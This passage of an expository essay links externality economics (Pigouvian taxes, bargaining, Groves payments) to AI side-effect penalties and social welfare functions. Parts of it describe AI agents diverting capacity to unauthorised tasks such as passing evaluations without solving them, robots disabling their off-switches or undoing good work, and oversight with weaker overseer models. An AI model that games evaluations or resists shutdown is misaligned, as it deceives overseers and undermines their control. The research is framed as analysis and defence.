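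Rewarding an agent for its effect on the total requires calculating what the total would be without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer simplify this by holding the other agents' actions fixed instead of working out how they would have reacted. The calculation can still be slow when there are many agents. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) considers self-driving cars that could shorten their own journeys at the expense of human drivers. It proposes giving this kind of reward only to the cars with the largest effect on traffic, so that fewer simulations are needed.

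### Learning the tax

A machine can also learn what tax to charge. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a "tax planner" alongside a group of learning agents. At each step, the planner receives the state of the environment and every agent's action. It takes a percentage of each agent's reward and shares out the proceeds as allowances, though it can save some for later. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance.

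Hua and colleagues tested agents in a game called Escape Room. An agent that goes to the door earns 10 if enough other agents are pulling a lever, and an agent that makes any other move loses 1. With two agents, one has to pull the lever, so the best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents, two have to pull it, and the best total is 8. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 so that another can earn 10, and agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely. With a tax planner, which taxed the agent that escaped and rewarded the ones that pulled the lever, the agents reached the best total and finished in a single step. Agents that learned to give each other rewards directly came close to the best total, but less stably.

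In a harder game, five agents collect apples worth 1 each. The apples stop growing if too much waste builds up, and cleaning earns nothing. In one run with the planner, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested. The harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the cleaner received large allowances.

The planner has access to every agent's true reward, information that governments usually lack. In the dye works example, it would have both sets of accounts. The proof that its taxes approximate the Pigouvian ones also treats each agent separately, leaving out how the agents influence one another. The experiments suggest that the method can work without this simplification, at least in small games.

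Even a simple penalty can help if it covers most of the harm an agent does to others. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) studied agents that move between patches of land and impose costs on each other by crowding. An agent that shares a patch with n − 1 others adds a fixed cost to each of them, so the researchers subtracted n − 1 times that cost from its reward. Total welfare rose from 1,977 to 2,203. Without the penalty, the agents learned to cluster so much that they would have done better by moving at random.

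When only the cooperative agents learned, the toll recovered about 63% of the welfare lost relative to random movement. The toll also failed to recover the whole loss in some other settings. It charges for crowding but not for how movement affects the supply of resources, so part of the externality remains.

A tax also reduces harm only if agents change their behaviour in response to it. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated agents that did not adapt their behaviour. Making them bear more of the harm they caused did not by itself make their interactions safer. Raising a separate tax on every transaction, harmful or not, from 0% to 30% sharply reduced welfare, while harm increased slightly.

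### Correcting the same harm twice

These methods can overshoot if someone combines them. Suppose the owner of the dye works already cares about the laundry's losses as much as the works' own profit, and would choose 4 units without a tax. With a tax of 4 as well, the owner maximises

12q − q² − 4q − 4q = 4q − q²,

and chooses 2 units. The combined gain is 8 × 2 − 2² = 12, the same as at 6 units. The owner's concern and the tax would each have solved the problem alone, but together they do no better than ignoring the damage.

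More generally, if the owner gives the laundry's losses a weight of w and pays a tax of t per unit, output is 6 − 2w − t/2. This equals 4 when t = 4(1 − w), so an owner who gives those losses half weight needs a tax of 2. An owner who also gave full weight to taxpayers would not cut output below 4, because the tax would be a loss to the works and an equal gain to the public.

Bargaining on top of a tax causes the same problem even if the owner is selfish. At 4 units, a small cut in output barely changes the owner's profit after tax but saves the laundry 4 per unit. The laundry can therefore pay the owner to cut output further. The two businesses' joint gain after tax is 4q − q², so they agree on 2 units. That leaves them 4 better off, but the government loses 8 in revenue.

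A machine could make this mistake if one engineer included the laundry's losses in its reward and another subtracted the tax bill, although either change would be correct on its own.

### When nobody knows the damage

An official who doesn't know the damage may set the wrong tax. With a tax of t, output is 6 − t/2, and the combined gain falls short of 16 by (4 − t)²/4. A tax of 3 is 1 less than the damage each unit does, but the shortfall is only 0.25. Any tax between 0 and 8 is better than no tax, but a tax of 10 would be worse, because it would reduce output to 1 and the combined gain to 7.

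An official could try different taxes and learn from the results. Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, study a tax designer who sees only the pattern of behaviour each tax produces once everyone has adjusted. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a planner who does not at first know what the agents want. The planner has to vary the incentives enough to find out, while keeping behaviour close to the social optimum.

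This second planner already knows the social cost of each outcome and learns only how to reach the best one. The official by the river may know neither. If output is 6 without a tax and 5 with a tax of 2, the official can work out that a tax of 4 would reduce output to 4. But the outputs under each tax would be the same if each unit did 2 of damage, and the best output would then be 5, so someone still has to measure the harm to the laundry.

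### Many victims, and victims with no voice

Bargaining becomes harder when the harm is spread widely. If the dye harmed 4,000 households instead of the laundry, and each lost £1 per unit, cutting output from 6 to 4 would save them £8,000 in total and cost the owner £4,000. If each household paid the owner £1.50 to make the cut, the households and the owner would all be better off. But each household saves only £2 from the cut, which may not be worth an evening spent negotiating. Each would also prefer the others to pay, since its water would be just as clean if they did.

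Giving every household the right to forbid the dye creates the opposite problem. The owner would need 4,000 permissions, and any household could refuse until it was offered most of the gain. Neither a tax nor a difference reward requires their agreement. A council negotiating for all the households might also solve the problem, if it knew how much the water was worth to them.

Some victims, such as animals, young children and people not yet born, can't bargain or send in reports for a Groves scheme. Suppose each unit of dye also does 2 of damage to people who will live by the river in fifty years. The best output is then 3, but a bargain between today's two businesses still leads to 4. An official could raise the tax to 6, and a designer could include the future losses in a machine's total, but both would have to estimate the harm without hearing from the people who will suffer it. A guardian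 could bargain for these victims, but would need an incentive to do it well.

### Damage that reaches a limit

In 1972 the economist David Starrett pointed out a problem with creating a market for harm. There is usually a limit to how much a victim can lose. Suppose the laundry earns 18 when the river is clean and closes if the damage would exceed that. Damage is then 4q for q up to 4.5 units of dye, and 18 for any larger amount.

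At 4 units the combined gain is still 16, but at 6 units it is now 36 − 18 = 18, so it would be better for the laundry to close. A tax of 4 on every unit would keep output at 4 and prevent the better outcome.

The limit can also mislead an official in the opposite direction. If the laundry earned 22, the combined gain at 6 units would be 14, and 4 units would be best. But at 6 units the laundry would already have closed, so making slightly less dye would not help it. An official who set the dye tax equal to the harm done by the last unit would charge nothing, and output would stay at 6.

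Starrett mainly criticized Arrow's idea of adding the missing markets. Suppose the laundry could sell permits to pollute. At any price above zero, it would want to sell an unlimited number, because its losses stop at 18 while its revenue keeps growing. At a price of zero, it would sell none, but the dye works would want 6. No price makes supply equal demand, so the market has no equilibrium. The first welfare theorem therefore doesn't help, because it only shows that an equilibrium would be efficient.

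The problem comes from using a single price per unit. If the government charges the dye works for the whole damage (the smaller of 4q and 18), the owner compares 16 at 4 units with 18 at 6 units and chooses correctly. Groves payments and difference rewards also make an agent compare whole outcomes. A bargain does too, and in this case the dye works could pay the laundry at least 18 to close.

### AI misalignment as an externality

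A company that uses AI can impose risks on other companies, much as the dye works imposes costs on the laundry. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms install computing capacity and hand it to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem it was meant to test. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

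Pinter assumes that a common loss, which destroys part of everyone's output, becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity in total. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is one example of harm outside an agent's own firm.

Market prices give the agents some reason to do useful work. When they divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and the agents value profit. But the common loss reduces profits without reducing the agents' scores. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less attractive to them, so they may divert even more capacity.

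This feedback can produce more than one stable outcome. In one of Pinter's examples, the agents could divert about 3% or about 87% of their capacity, depending on how much they expect each other to divert. A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable.

Each owner takes wages and the common risk as given when deciding how much capacity to install. But if all firms install more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, and this higher risk directly reduces people's expected income and leads the agents to divert still more. No owner counts these effects, because each firm's share in them is negligible.

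Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would raise human welfare, provided there is some diversion and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. In a numerical example, the market installs 1 unit of capacity, but welfare is highest at about 0.86. At the market's level, a little more capacity costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141 per unit.

The result can reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If the device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The higher price draws the software makers' agents back to useful work, so total diversion can fall and welfare can rise. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises total human welfare, but a charge on capacity in the other sector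 lowers it.

A charge on capacity falls on all capacity, useful or not, although the harm comes from diverted capacity. It resembles a tax on the dye works' output instead of on the dye it releases. Pinter finds that better monitoring, which seems like a more direct solution, doesn't always raise welfare. If every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the benefit. Moving a little spending from capacity to checking can still help.

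The model shows how markets could install too much AI, but not whether they do. To gauge the size of the effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little extra risk for now, but their adverse scenarios imply much greater losses. These values are guesses, and they come from the kind of system under study.

### The first welfare theorem with AI agents

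Pinter's agents choose how to use a firm's capacity, but their scores don't count towards welfare. The first welfare theorem usually assumes that the people who choose are also the people whose welfare counts. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for economies in which AI systems also make choices. An AI system can be a tool, a delegate that chooses on a person's behalf, or a being whose own welfare counts. Perrier doesn't claim that any current system is in the last group.

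The restated theorem says that a competitive equilibrium is efficient if seven conditions hold. Two are close to the usual ones, such as taking prices as given. The other five concern autonomy:

- A decision or procedure settles whose welfare counts before trading starts.
- Each right that matters to someone's welfare has a price, an owner or legal protection.
- Each delegate chooses what its principal would have chosen, if necessary because a charge corrects its objective.
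- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing rules that govern it.
- Buyers can verify what they are buying, including where it came from and who is liable for it.

The proof is then almost the same as before. If another allocation were better for someone and worse for nobody, it would cost more than people have to spend. Perrier also puts prices on rights, and counts a delegate's spending as part of its principal's.

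The condition on delegates covers an AI that shops for you using a slightly inaccurate estimate of what you want. Perrier shows that if the AI's error is limited, so is your loss. Suppose its score for each basket of goods is within 3 of what the basket is worth to you. It might undervalue the best basket by 3 and overvalue another by 3, so the basket it buys can be up to 6 worse than the best one. If the error has no limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

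The condition on manipulation rules out what Perrier calls autonomy externalities, which work through attention, beliefs or the formation of preferences. An AI company might sell a cheap service and also change what its customers want. The market could clear at a price everyone accepts even though the customers are worse off.

Perrier acknowledges that unfaithful agents, externalities and hidden information are familiar market failures, but argues that AI could make them much more common. The restated theorem is useful mainly as a checklist, because its conditions are very demanding. If one fails, the market might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

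Perrier suggests correcting manipulation with a price equal to the harm it does, as a Pigouvian tax would. This is harder than taxing dye, because manipulation changes the customer's preferences. Suppose an AI persuades you to want a product that you would have paid £5 to avoid, and you now value it at £20. Judged by your new preferences, the AI has benefited you, but judged by your old ones, it has done you £5 of harm. Perrier holds that satisfying a preference someone else has induced is not equivalent to satisfying one you formed yourself. A regulator would therefore need to know which preferences the AI had induced before setting the price.

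## Against what baseline should a machine's side effects be measured?

Taxes, difference rewards and Groves payments all need someone to measure or report the harm. A designer often can't foresee what harm a machine will do, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects without listing them.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase that is in its way. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls, short out a socket or do many other things. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. They expect most side effects to be bad because the world already partly reflects people's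 preferences.

### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why leaving something out of an objective can be dangerous. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward.

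One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels can't fall below 0 and start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, for a total of 16. If the system maximises the sum of the first two, they rise to about 7.1 each while the others fall to 0, and the total drops to about 14.1. If it also has to keep the last two at 5, the first two rise only to 5 each, but the total rises to 20.

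Keeping the missing attributes constant solves the problem in general, as long as the objective values the other attributes correctly. But a designer can't tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has thought of. Even a complete list of attributes might not be enough, because *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an objective that includes all the right attributes can still lead to catastrophe.

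A penalty for changing the world is a rough substitute for the list. The robot's reward becomes

r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

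- *Starting state*: the world as it was when the robot began.
- *Inaction*: the world as it would be now if the robot had never done anything.
- *Stepwise inaction*: the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing on its latest step.

Combining several of their examples shows how each baseline can go wrong. A robot gets 10 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The belt also carries a plate of sushi, which a customer is about to eat. The robot has to open a door to get in, and if the door stays open, the wind will later knock over a lamp.

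After rescuing the vase, the robot can close the door, take the sushi off the belt or put the vase back, and it loses 1 point for each of these actions. With the first two baselines, it also loses 3 points for each object (vase, sushi or lamp) that ends up in a different condition from the baseline. With the third, it instead loses 3 points whenever an action immediately changes an object's condition.

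| After rescuing the vase, the robot | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes the door | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| closes the door and takes the sushi | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| closes the door and puts the vase back | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| leaves the door open | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The designer would want the robot to close the door and do nothing else, but that behavior doesn't score highest under any of the baselines.

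The starting-state baseline penalises a robot for changes that would have happened without it. For example, if a customer is about to eat sushi that was uneaten at the start, the robot minimises its penalty by taking the sushi away.

The inaction baseline rewards the robot for undoing its own good work. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore does best by collecting its 10 points and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

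The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Opening the door doesn't affect the lamp immediately. The lamp falls on a later step, and it would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing on that step, so the baseline includes a fallen lamp too.

Designers can compare forecasts instead of present states. The robot then loses 3 points for opening the door, because the forecast includes a fallen lamp, and it doesn't get them back by closing the door afterwards. If every change to the forecast counts, the robot loses another 3 points for closing the door, because that saves the lamp. It also loses 3 for rescuing the vase, so it gets 4 points if it leaves the door open and 0 if it closes it.

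*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends the inaction baseline and rewarding the result of the task instead of the act. If the robot gets its 10 points only when the vase is intact at the end, then putting the vase back leaves the robot with −2. Closing the door and doing nothing else is then the best option, with 6.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that some tasks have no clear end state to reward. They also point out that a robot has an incentive to avoid being switched off if it keeps earning points for a finished task.

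Doing nothing can cause harm. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it will crash. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it doesn't penalize the car for spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

### Measuring lost options

Counting damaged objects requires a list of objects. To avoid needing one, researchers have measured deviation by how much an action reduces what the robot could do later.

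The simplest version penalises the robot if it can't get back to the baseline state. But once the robot has done one irreversible thing, the penalty is at its maximum, so the robot gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares access to every possible state. The reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the robot needs to get there and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the robot can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

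d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0).

In one test, a robot has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the robot can still move it. Neither route lets the robot restore the exact starting position, so the simple penalty is the same for both. If the short route puts 60% of states out of reach and the long one 10%, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.6 and 0.1, with γ set to 1 so that distance doesn't matter.

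In the experiments, the simple penalty failed this test with all three baselines, and relative reachability passed with all three. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose β for each method by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score, which counted side effects. A designer who doesn't know what the side effects are can't calculate that score.

### Preserving other goals

*Attainable utility preservation* compares how well the robot could pursue various other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions that it doesn't try to maximise. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return the robot could get after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

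Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing. A weight λ, which has the same role as β, multiplies the penalty.

Suppose a factory robot could get a return of 10 for keeping the floor clean and 10 for making widgets. If spilling paint would reduce the first return to 4 and leave the second unchanged, the penalty is 6/20 = 0.3.

The formula also penalises gains, because a robot that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. If only losses counted, it could disable the switch without a penalty.

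Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small simulated worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. A robot with no penalty passed two of the tests, one with relative reachability passed three, and one with the full method passed all five. The full method used a perfect model of the world to look ahead, and without that model the robot disabled its off-switch. When the baseline was the starting state, the robot blocked a pallet that it should have left alone.

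Random rewards contain no information about what people value, yet as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. Broken equipment, for example, makes it harder to manufacture any kind of widget.

In a related 2020 approach, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the robot for being able to complete possible *future tasks*. Each task is to reach a particular state, and its value is γⁿ if the robot needs n steps to get there. The reward is proportional to the average value of the tasks. A robot that breaks a vase loses the value of every task that needs the vase intact.

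This reward alone would lead the robot to take the customer's sushi, since some future tasks might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary second robot that starts from the inaction baseline. If the real robot needs n steps to complete a task and the imaginary one needs m, the task's value is γ raised to the larger of n and m. When γ is 0.9, a task that takes the real robot two steps and the imaginary one four is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The real robot gains nothing from making a task easier than it would have been by default. If the sushi would have been eaten anyway, tasks that need it are worth 0 whatever the robot does.

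They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness. They also set β without using information about side effects, by choosing the highest value that still let the robot complete its task. In four small worlds, the exact method avoided both side effects and interference. A neural network that approximated it was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, which was too large for the exact method, the approximation caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the penalty.

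### Other people's options

All three methods measure what the robot itself could do. If a tall robot puts a short person's tools on a high shelf, its own options barely change, because it can easily take them down again.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead include other agents' expected returns in the robot's reward. When the robot finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra

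α · Σ P(V) · V(s),

discounted by one step. Each V is a function that might describe how well others can do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient". This resembles the weight that the owner of the dye works gave to the laundry's losses, but the robot also has to estimate what others will want to do.

In a related experiment, two agents worked at the same time and had to share a key to a factory. The first agent received its own reward plus α times the second agent's reward.

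| Caring coefficient α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so it is worthwhile once α is above 1/90. When α is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which leaves the first worse off by 8 and the second better off by 8.

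This method can reward the robot for actively helping others as well as for avoiding harm. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The robot then loses reward for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for making them better off. A large enough benefit to the robot itself could still outweigh the harm.

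The method proposed by Alamdari and colleagues requires the designer to know more than a general penalty does. They leave open how to find a realistic set of functions for other agents and how to compare rewards on different scales. They also warn that a robot might put off finishing its task to delay the penalty for harming others.

### Being worse off than what?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what it means to harm someone. On one view, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline. On another, it harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it, which corresponds to the inaction baseline. The second view seems better when your situation would have changed even without the act. If a doctor slows a fatal disease, the patient is still worse off next month than today, but the doctor hasn't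 harmed them.

The second view has trouble with backup causes. Suppose a dye factory ruins the laundry, but a second factory would have released just as much dye if the first had not. The laundry is no worse off than it would have been without the first factory, so on this view the first factory did no harm. A machine with an inaction baseline would receive no penalty for ruining the laundry in this case.

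It also has trouble with failures to help. Suppose a robot could give the laundry a filter worth 10 but keeps it. The laundry is 10 worse off than if the robot had handed the filter over, but most people wouldn't call this harm. A baseline of "doing nothing" gives the right answer here, but only because keeping the filter counts as doing nothing.

In 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition of harm that uses causal models and a *default* level of utility. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative would have been and is below their default. To test whether the first works caused the laundry's ruin, we can hold fixed that the second works released no dye. The laundry would then have survived without the first works' dye, so the first works is the cause. The robot that keeps its filter does no harm if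 the laundry's default is what it earns without a filter.

The definition doesn't determine the default. The dye does harm if the default is what the laundry would earn beside a clean river, but it may do none if the default is what the laundry earns beside a river that has been dirty for decades. Choosing between these defaults requires a judgement about what the laundry is entitled to, as choosing the fallback in bargaining did. The default also differs from the zero point of welfare, since an act can harm someone whose life is still well worth living.

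In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that the default course of events may be bad, but they don't count its results as side effects because the robot didn't cause them.

Chance makes the baseline harder to find. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person who enters a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The robot shouldn't interfere if the person is going to knock the vase over, and shouldn't break it if the person isn't. A baseline that averages over the two cases contains 0.9 of a vase, which is wrong in both. The robot has to know what would have happened on this occasion, and the researchers don't see how to find that out except in a simulation.

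### Can a penalty do without values?

Lindner and colleagues object that a general penalty treats good and bad effects alike. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one process produces a tonne of toxic waste, another produces three tonnes of oxygen, and both make the same amount of the product, the AI chooses the toxic process. Raising β doesn't help, because the toxic process still has the lower penalty, and the AI keeps choosing it until β is high enough to make it shut the plant down. The penalty could also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

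Choosing β can also require knowing how large the harm is. At the dye works, a penalty of β for each unit of dye would act like a Pigouvian tax, so the designer would still have to know how much damage each unit does.

Defenders can reply that designers need much less knowledge to write a penalty than to give a full account of what people value. The success of random auxiliary rewards supports this, at least in small simulated worlds. The method is also meant only to prevent irreversible damage while designers find and correct mistakes in the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the robot from doing nothing to doing damage.

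The reply seems strong for broken equipment but weak for many ordinary externalities. If the river clears overnight, a machine at the dye works can restore it by stopping production. With γ equal to 1, relative reachability may then give almost no penalty while the laundry loses 24. The loss would count only if the machine's description of the world included something the machine couldn't restore, such as the laundry's bank balance, and someone would have to know that the laundry matters before including it.

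A recent successor to attainable utility preservation relies on more knowledge of values than the original does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several "overseers", which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action.

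Their method adjusts the penalty's weight λ as the agent acts. After each step, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate of violations and η sets how fast λ changes. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it if the baseline action is always harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

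They tested this on text-based games in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between actions that could involve deception, theft or other wrongs. Five overseers used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In one game, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% without oversight and 10.9% with oversight and a target of 10%. Its average reward fell only from 54 to 49, whereas always choosing the safest action earned 35. The method also kept violations close to the target in a test with a coding agent instructed to misbehave.

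The games had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. Finding that action requires judging what counts as a violation, and a general penalty was supposed to avoid such judgements. The formula still penalises good deviations. If an overseer gives the baseline a score of 6, an action scoring 9 gets the same penalty as one scoring 3.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, which would be too late if the first violation were irreversible.

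## Can welfare economics specify what a machine should pursue?

Penalties for side effects are meant to limit harm without specifying what people value. Welfare economists start by specifying it in a social welfare function, which a machine could in principle maximise.

### Direct and social alignment

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, ask which people. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues society's goals and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

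The same harm can be either kind of failure. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed to do what its operator wanted. If he finds out and keeps running it anyway, the system is doing what he wants and is failing only society.

Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal form of social alignment, which assumes that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice the system might face, and that society itself builds, operates and fully controls the system. Social alignment is then the same as direct alignment, because society is the operator. A perfect altruist could operate the system instead, but would become a dictator if they misjudged what society wanted.

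If society has complete preferences, a social welfare function might represent them. Korinek and Balwit give two main examples, the utilitarian sum and a rule named after Rawls that counts only the worst-off person. The choice between them matters at the dye works. If the laundry would earn 30 beside a clean river, a machine in charge of the works would make these decisions:

| What the machine maximises | Output | Dye works | Laundry | Total |
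|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's profit | 6 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| The sum | 4 | 32 | 14 | 46 |
| The lower of the two earnings | 2.2 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |

The table treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone. Korinek and Balwit note that under this assumption a utilitarian maximises total consumption regardless of who gets it. They also warn that social welfare functions usually leave out duties. A designer could subtract points for breaking a duty, but would have to decide how many.

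### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that three premises leave only one kind of social welfare function:

- Each person's preferences about lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good for society. Economists call this condition *Pareto indifference*.

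Apart from an added constant, the social value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

If we also require an outcome to be socially better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

An example with two people shows why the premises lead to a sum. A storm has damaged Ann's roof and Ben's. Each has a utility of 1 with a repaired roof and 0 without, and neither cares about the other's roof. A coin toss could decide the repairs in two ways. In the first, both roofs get repaired on heads and neither on tails. In the second, only Ann's gets repaired on heads and only Ben's on tails.

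Ann has an even chance of a repair in both tosses, and so does Ben. Both are indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the tosses are equally good for society. By the second premise, the social value of a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. Therefore

W(both) + W(neither) = W(Ann only) + W(Ben only).

This is the test for additivity that the skater example failed. If we set W(neither) to 0, the value of repairing both roofs equals the value of repairing Ann's plus the value of repairing Ben's, and those two values are the weights.

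The theorem is a problem for anyone who prefers a different rule. A rule that multiplies utilities, or counts only the worst-off person, assigns 1 to repairing both roofs and 0 to every other outcome, so the first toss has an expected value of 0.5 and the second 0. Yet neither Ann nor Ben cares which toss takes place. Someone who prefers the first toss because it can't leave one neighbour dry and the other wet has to give up Pareto indifference.

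### Where the weights come from

Suppose there are enough materials for only one roof. With equal weights, repairing Ann's roof is exactly as good as repairing Ben's. If Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 1, the machine should repair Ann's. Both functions satisfy all three premises, so the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

Equal weights don't solve this problem, because each person's utility has its own scale. If Ben owns a second house and hardly notices the leak, we could give his repair a utility of 0.1 instead of 1, and the sum would then favour Ann.

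In Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights, an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person. The observer still has to compare what a dry bedroom is worth to Ann with what it is worth to Ben. Sen and the economist John Weymark also questioned whether the numbers in the theorem measure welfare. Those numbers represent preferences between gambles, and a person who hates taking risks doesn't necessarily benefit less from good fortune.

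Leaving the choice to the market still requires weighting people's welfare. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a perfect market maximises a social welfare function whose weights depend on what people own at the start, so people who start with little are given little weight.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise. Suppose only one roof can be repaired, and Ann and Ben are weighted equally. Repairing Ann's roof, repairing Ben's and tossing a coin to decide then all have the same score. Diamond thought the coin toss was better than simply choosing Ann, because it gives Ben a fair chance. But by the independence axiom, a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them.

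Some rules rank the coin toss higher, as Diamond does. One is to maximise the product of the two neighbours' expected utilities, which is 0 if either is certain to get the repair and ½ × ½ = ¼ if they toss for it. Tossing the coin doesn't increase the sum, so a machine that maximises the sum could settle every tie in alphabetical order and always give Ann the repair.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of society should, if anything, meet a higher standard of rationality than those who decide for themselves. Diamond's view also leads to odd behaviour if only the remaining options matter. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, the official again faces a choice between repairing Ann's roof and tossing a coin, and if tossing was better before, it should be better now. The official would have to keep tossing and would never repair either roof.

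Diamond's defenders can say that Ben has already had a fair chance, so he doesn't need another. This reply makes the history of the decision part of the outcome, as in Sen's comprehensive outcomes. If going without a repair is worse by 0.1 for someone who was given no chance of getting one, giving the repair straight to Ann has a total of 0.9 and tossing the coin has a total of 1. The toss now has the higher total, and we don't have to give up any axiom.

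The redescription creates two problems. Harsanyi's proof requires society to rank every lottery over outcomes, including a fair toss whose prize is "a repair for Ann, with no fair toss". That lottery can't exist, so it is hard to say how anyone should rank it. The designer also has to decide how bad unfairness is, and 0.1 was only a guess.

### Arrow's theorem and partial rankings

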